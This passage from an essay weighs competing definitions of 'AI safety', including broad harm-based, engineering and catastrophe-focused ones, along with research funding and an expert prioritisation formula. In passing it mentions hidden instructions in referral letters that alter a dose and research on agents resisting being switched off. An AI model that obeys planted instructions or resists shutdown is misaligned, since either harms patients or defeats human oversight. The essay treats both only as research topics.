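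To support the third premise, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community can choose any project open to the other two, and others besides, so it should prevent at least as much harm.

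They also expect that defining AI safety in terms of catastrophic risk would lead to gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only one might explain how the result applies to future models. That team would probably already accept this definition, so the field would favour its members over equally good researchers who do not.

The comparison assumes that the first community chooses well. Suppose a funder can pay for one project. In its own field, the average project prevents 10 injuries and the best prevents 20. In other fields, the average is also 10, but the best prevents 30. A narrow panel that knows its field will choose the project that prevents 20. A broad panel that can judge every field will choose the one that prevents 30. But if the broad panel cannot compare the fields and in effect chooses at random, its choice will prevent about 10 injuries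 on average. These numbers are invented, but funders do have to find reviewers who understand the proposals.

Some people worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not. The answer depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure. A project that reduced the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which few hospital studies could match, but a reduction of one in a billion would save only eight. People would still disagree under a broad definition, but they would at least argue about the probabilities instead of about who belongs in the field.

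### Does a label for every harm still help?

"Preventing harm from AI" is so broad a description of a field that a student who joins it does not know whether to study statistics, cryptography or law. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a related objection, that their definition is so broad that it is trivial, by listing research that it excludes. It excludes much work on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, on explanations that people deserve even when they prevent no harm, and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. It also excludes work on using AI to improve people's lives, for example through new forms of political representation.

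That list shows that the definition has limits, but it does not help the student choose a method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the engineering definition because it favours some methods over others, so they would probably say that a field's name shouldn't determine that choice. Medicine has a similarly broad name, and nobody expects it to determine how a surgeon operates. But medicine also has named specialties with their own training and examinations. A broad field of AI safety would need the same, so people would still need narrower terms for most practical purposes.

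The limits also depend on what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the use of artists' work as training data without their consent. Research on preventing a company from using an illustrator's drawings this way would therefore be AI safety, while research on what the company owes her afterwards would mostly fall outside it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, raises a similar question about whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Exhaust fumes harm people, so a broad definition of car safety would include them, though an airbag designer could do nothing about them.

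### The case for a narrower meaning

An advantage of a narrow engineering definition is that it attaches duties to the word "safe". A buyer who knows that the word has this meaning can ask for a hazard analysis and expect to get one. Khlaaf and West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* says that the traditional definition was first meant for critical infrastructure and defence systems, where properties such as reliability and availability have since become fundamental requirements. The paper accepts that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of a model's capabilities, but such tests do not examine hazards in a particular context, as safety engineers traditionally do.

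Engineers face pressure to address more than physical harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) reports that governments and researchers increasingly consider preventing physical harm necessary but not sufficient for safe AI. Habli and McDermid (2024), writing in a newsletter for engineers of safety-critical systems, ask whether their profession can realistically take on less tangible harms. The question is reasonable, because someone trained to work out how a valve might stick has no special skill in judging whether loan software is fair.

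The main argument for restricting the word to catastrophe is that it keeps attention on catastrophic risks. The essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes how "AI safety" spread to subjects such as car crashes, after which people worried about extinction popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution. The narrow definition also suits documents in which a company decides what would make it delay a launch, since it could hardly delay for every conceivable harm. Silva and Oduro describe this definition as dominant in leading developers' safety frameworks.

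The two restrictions exclude different work. If the word covers only catastrophe, it leaves out injuries such as a patient getting the wrong dose or a cyclist being forced into the kerb. Doctors, carmakers and their regulators already study such injuries, but a researcher who wants to know whether pharmacists catch a chatbot's errors may not fit into either medicine or computer science. If the word covers only engineering, it is most likely to exclude theoretical work, such as the philosophical study of power-seeking, and legal work, such as a proposal to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Neither definition covers people whom loan software unfairly rejects. Their cases can be studied in AI ethics, provided that the field has funding.

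Harding and Kirk-Giannini's criticism of the engineering definition applies only if engineering means a set of methods. Under the risk-based definition that Habli uses, a philosopher's argument that an agent might resist being switched off is relevant if people could die as a result. An engineer might not know where to put the argument in a risk matrix, but she would have no reason to say it isn't about safety.

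### Shared management and shared words

Qi and colleagues think anyone managing AI risks should deal explicitly with both safety and security, whatever definitions they prefer. People can do this without merging the terms. NIST's framework for managing AI risk lists safety and security as two characteristics of "trustworthy" AI and recommends different sources of guidance for each. The International Atomic Energy Agency recently suggested that the separate communities for nuclear safety and nuclear security should collaborate and share more knowledge.

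Chang and colleagues at Cisco go further and put both subjects in one framework, but it still has two lists. One classifies attacks by 19 aims and 40 techniques, and the other covers harmful content.

A hospital could also manage all the risks of its chatbot in one list. One row might be "a wrong dose reaches a patient", with entries for a model error, a tampered database and a missed check, and the name of the person responsible for each. The hospital could give the list almost any title, but the name of the team might matter more, because a nurse who suspects that the chatbot gives worse advice about older patients is unlikely to report it to a department called "security". The hospital can solve that problem with one address for all reports, whatever its teams are called.

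Separate terms cause problems when nobody is responsible for the cases that fall between them. Qi and colleagues describe a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, that explicitly excluded research on protecting these systems against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on such defences through another programme. Going by these descriptions, a team studying why a car's camera misreads stop signs could ask the NSF to fund work on dirty signs and DARPA to fund work on signs with misleading stickers, but neither programme would be an obvious funder for research on the weakness behind both failures. Calling both programmes "AI safety" would not fix this unless one of them also changed its rules.

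A common vocabulary does not unite people by itself. Roytburg and Miller, who want safety and ethics researchers to work together more, observe that subfields often share terms but differ in motivation and scope. In addition to a common word, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. People could make these institutional changes under any name.

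### Stating the harm, the cause and the property

Another option is to keep the word "safety" but require authors to specify which harm they mean, what causes it, and which property of the system is supposed to prevent it. A vendor could then no longer just call its medical assistant safe. It might claim that the assistant seldom injures patients (the harm) through unprovoked errors (the cause), because its answers are accurate (the property). It might separately claim that criminals seldom obtain forged prescriptions by manipulating the assistant, because it resists such attempts. A buyer can see that the two claims need different evidence.

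The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) explains why the details are necessary. Participants defined safety differently but agreed that it depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. The meaning also varies with the technology. In aviation, "safety" could mean that an autonomous aircraft avoids collisions. In generative AI, it could mean that a model does not invent facts, and in programming languages, *type safety*, which prevents errors such as treating text as a number.

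*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a good example of stating scope. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the May 2026 meeting behind it. The document covers technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so someone who works on those cars can quickly tell that it is not for her. But its title uses "AI Safety" without qualification, and many people will see only the title.

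Qualifiers can also mislead. Researchers used to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety, and the essay on "alignment" and "safety" objects that these labels assumed extinction was far off. The labels also grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, though the two fields were almost entirely separate. A vendor can also choose a flattering qualifier. A chatbot that gives dangerous doses may still be "safe against prompt injection". Stating the kind of safety makes a claim easier to check, but the buyer still has to ask about the kinds the vendor left out.

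Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, so better labels would not satisfy them.

### How a common vocabulary made a list of priorities

Authors who qualify their terms need to know what other people mean by them. Gekker and colleagues recommend a standard taxonomy of "AI security" and related terms, including safety, alignment and control. They note that "control", for instance, can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of safeguards for very advanced ones.

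Gekker and colleagues suggest a public glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how different groups use the terms, and workshops that bring together researchers in security, safety, alignment and ethics. They also propose looking for ambiguous terms in laws and testing whether new definitions help people understand. They warn against standardising too early, because some disputes about words reflect disagreements about substance that a glossary cannot settle. Their own definition of AI security is broad and includes using AI to improve cyber defence, but they state it openly and explain that national security strategy is not their main subject.

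They chose their priorities in four steps:

1. They interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up about 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 experts then added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.
2. They converted the ratings to a steeper scale, on which 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged them.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing.
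4. They combined the results in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula favours easy projects that few people have started. If two projects are equally important and difficult, one that nobody has attempted scores four times as high as one with three existing efforts. The taxonomy had the tenth-highest score, 0.51, but came ninth in the published list of cost-effective projects because Gekker and colleagues listed one higher-scoring project only under importance. Its importance score was 15.2, well below the 35.2 of the tenth most important project, so the experts' ratings support it more as a low-effort improvement than as an urgent one.

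Even that result rests on one person's opinion. The published average and spread fit only one combination of ratings, in which ten experts rated the taxonomy and gave it one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s:

(100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 15.2

The single rating of 5 accounted for 100 of the 152 points. If that expert had chosen 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21, and the taxonomy would have dropped off the list because the next project scored 0.48. If instead one of the experts who chose 4 had chosen 5, the taxonomy would have risen to sixth by score. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the steep scale can give individual ratings a lot of influence.

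The workshop's 14 participants worked in cybersecurity and AI, in AI policy and national security, or in both. AI ethics was not a recorded category, though ethics researchers would also use a common vocabulary. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring the company business. This financial interest matters more for the paper's proposals on testing and auditing than for a glossary.

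### One funding call, rewritten

An invented foundation offers £1 million for "research on AI safety". Applicants could interpret this in at least four ways, so the foundation considers four clearer versions:

- **Broad:** "We fund research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI."
- **Engineering:** "We fund the use of safety engineering to prevent AI systems from injuring people or damaging property or the environment."
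- **Catastrophe:** "We fund research that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from future AI systems."
- **Qualified:** "We fund research on injuries to patients (harm) from unprovoked errors by medical AI (cause), and on making those errors rarer or easier for staff to catch (property). Attacks are out of scope."

| Project | Broad | Engineering | Catastrophe | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a triage tool misses women's heart attacks | Yes | Yes, for the injuries | No | Yes |
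| Whether pharmacists catch a chatbot's wrong doses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden instructions in referral letters that change a dose | Yes | Yes, if attacks count as hazards | No | No |
| Whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a nerve agent | Yes | Doubtful, as a test of ability without a context of use | Yes, if the result applies to future models | No |
| A philosophical study of whether agents would resist being switched off | Yes | No | Yes | No |
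| A way for patients to challenge a triage decision | No, unless it also prevents harm | No | No | No |

The broad call admits five of the six projects, but the foundation then needs reviewers who can compare a hospital study with a philosophical argument. The qualified call admits only two, because the foundation chose a small subject. It could have written an equally precise call about attacks or disobedient agents. With the qualified call, the team studying referral letters can see that it is ineligible before spending weeks on an application.

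The foundation could also combine the two approaches. It could use the broad definition to divide its budget between kinds of harm, then issue a qualified call for each, with reviewers who know that subject. No kind of harm would then get less funding merely because of the word "safety". However, the foundation would have to divide the money before seeing the proposals, so it might fund a mediocre study under one call while rejecting an excellent one under another. It would also need a rule for projects that fit more than one call, such as a study of wrong doses caused by both model errors and tampering.

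The project to help patients challenge decisions is ineligible under all four versions unless it also prevents harm. The foundation could widen "safety" to include it, but that would remove the only limit in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. A separate programme on patients' rights would be simpler.
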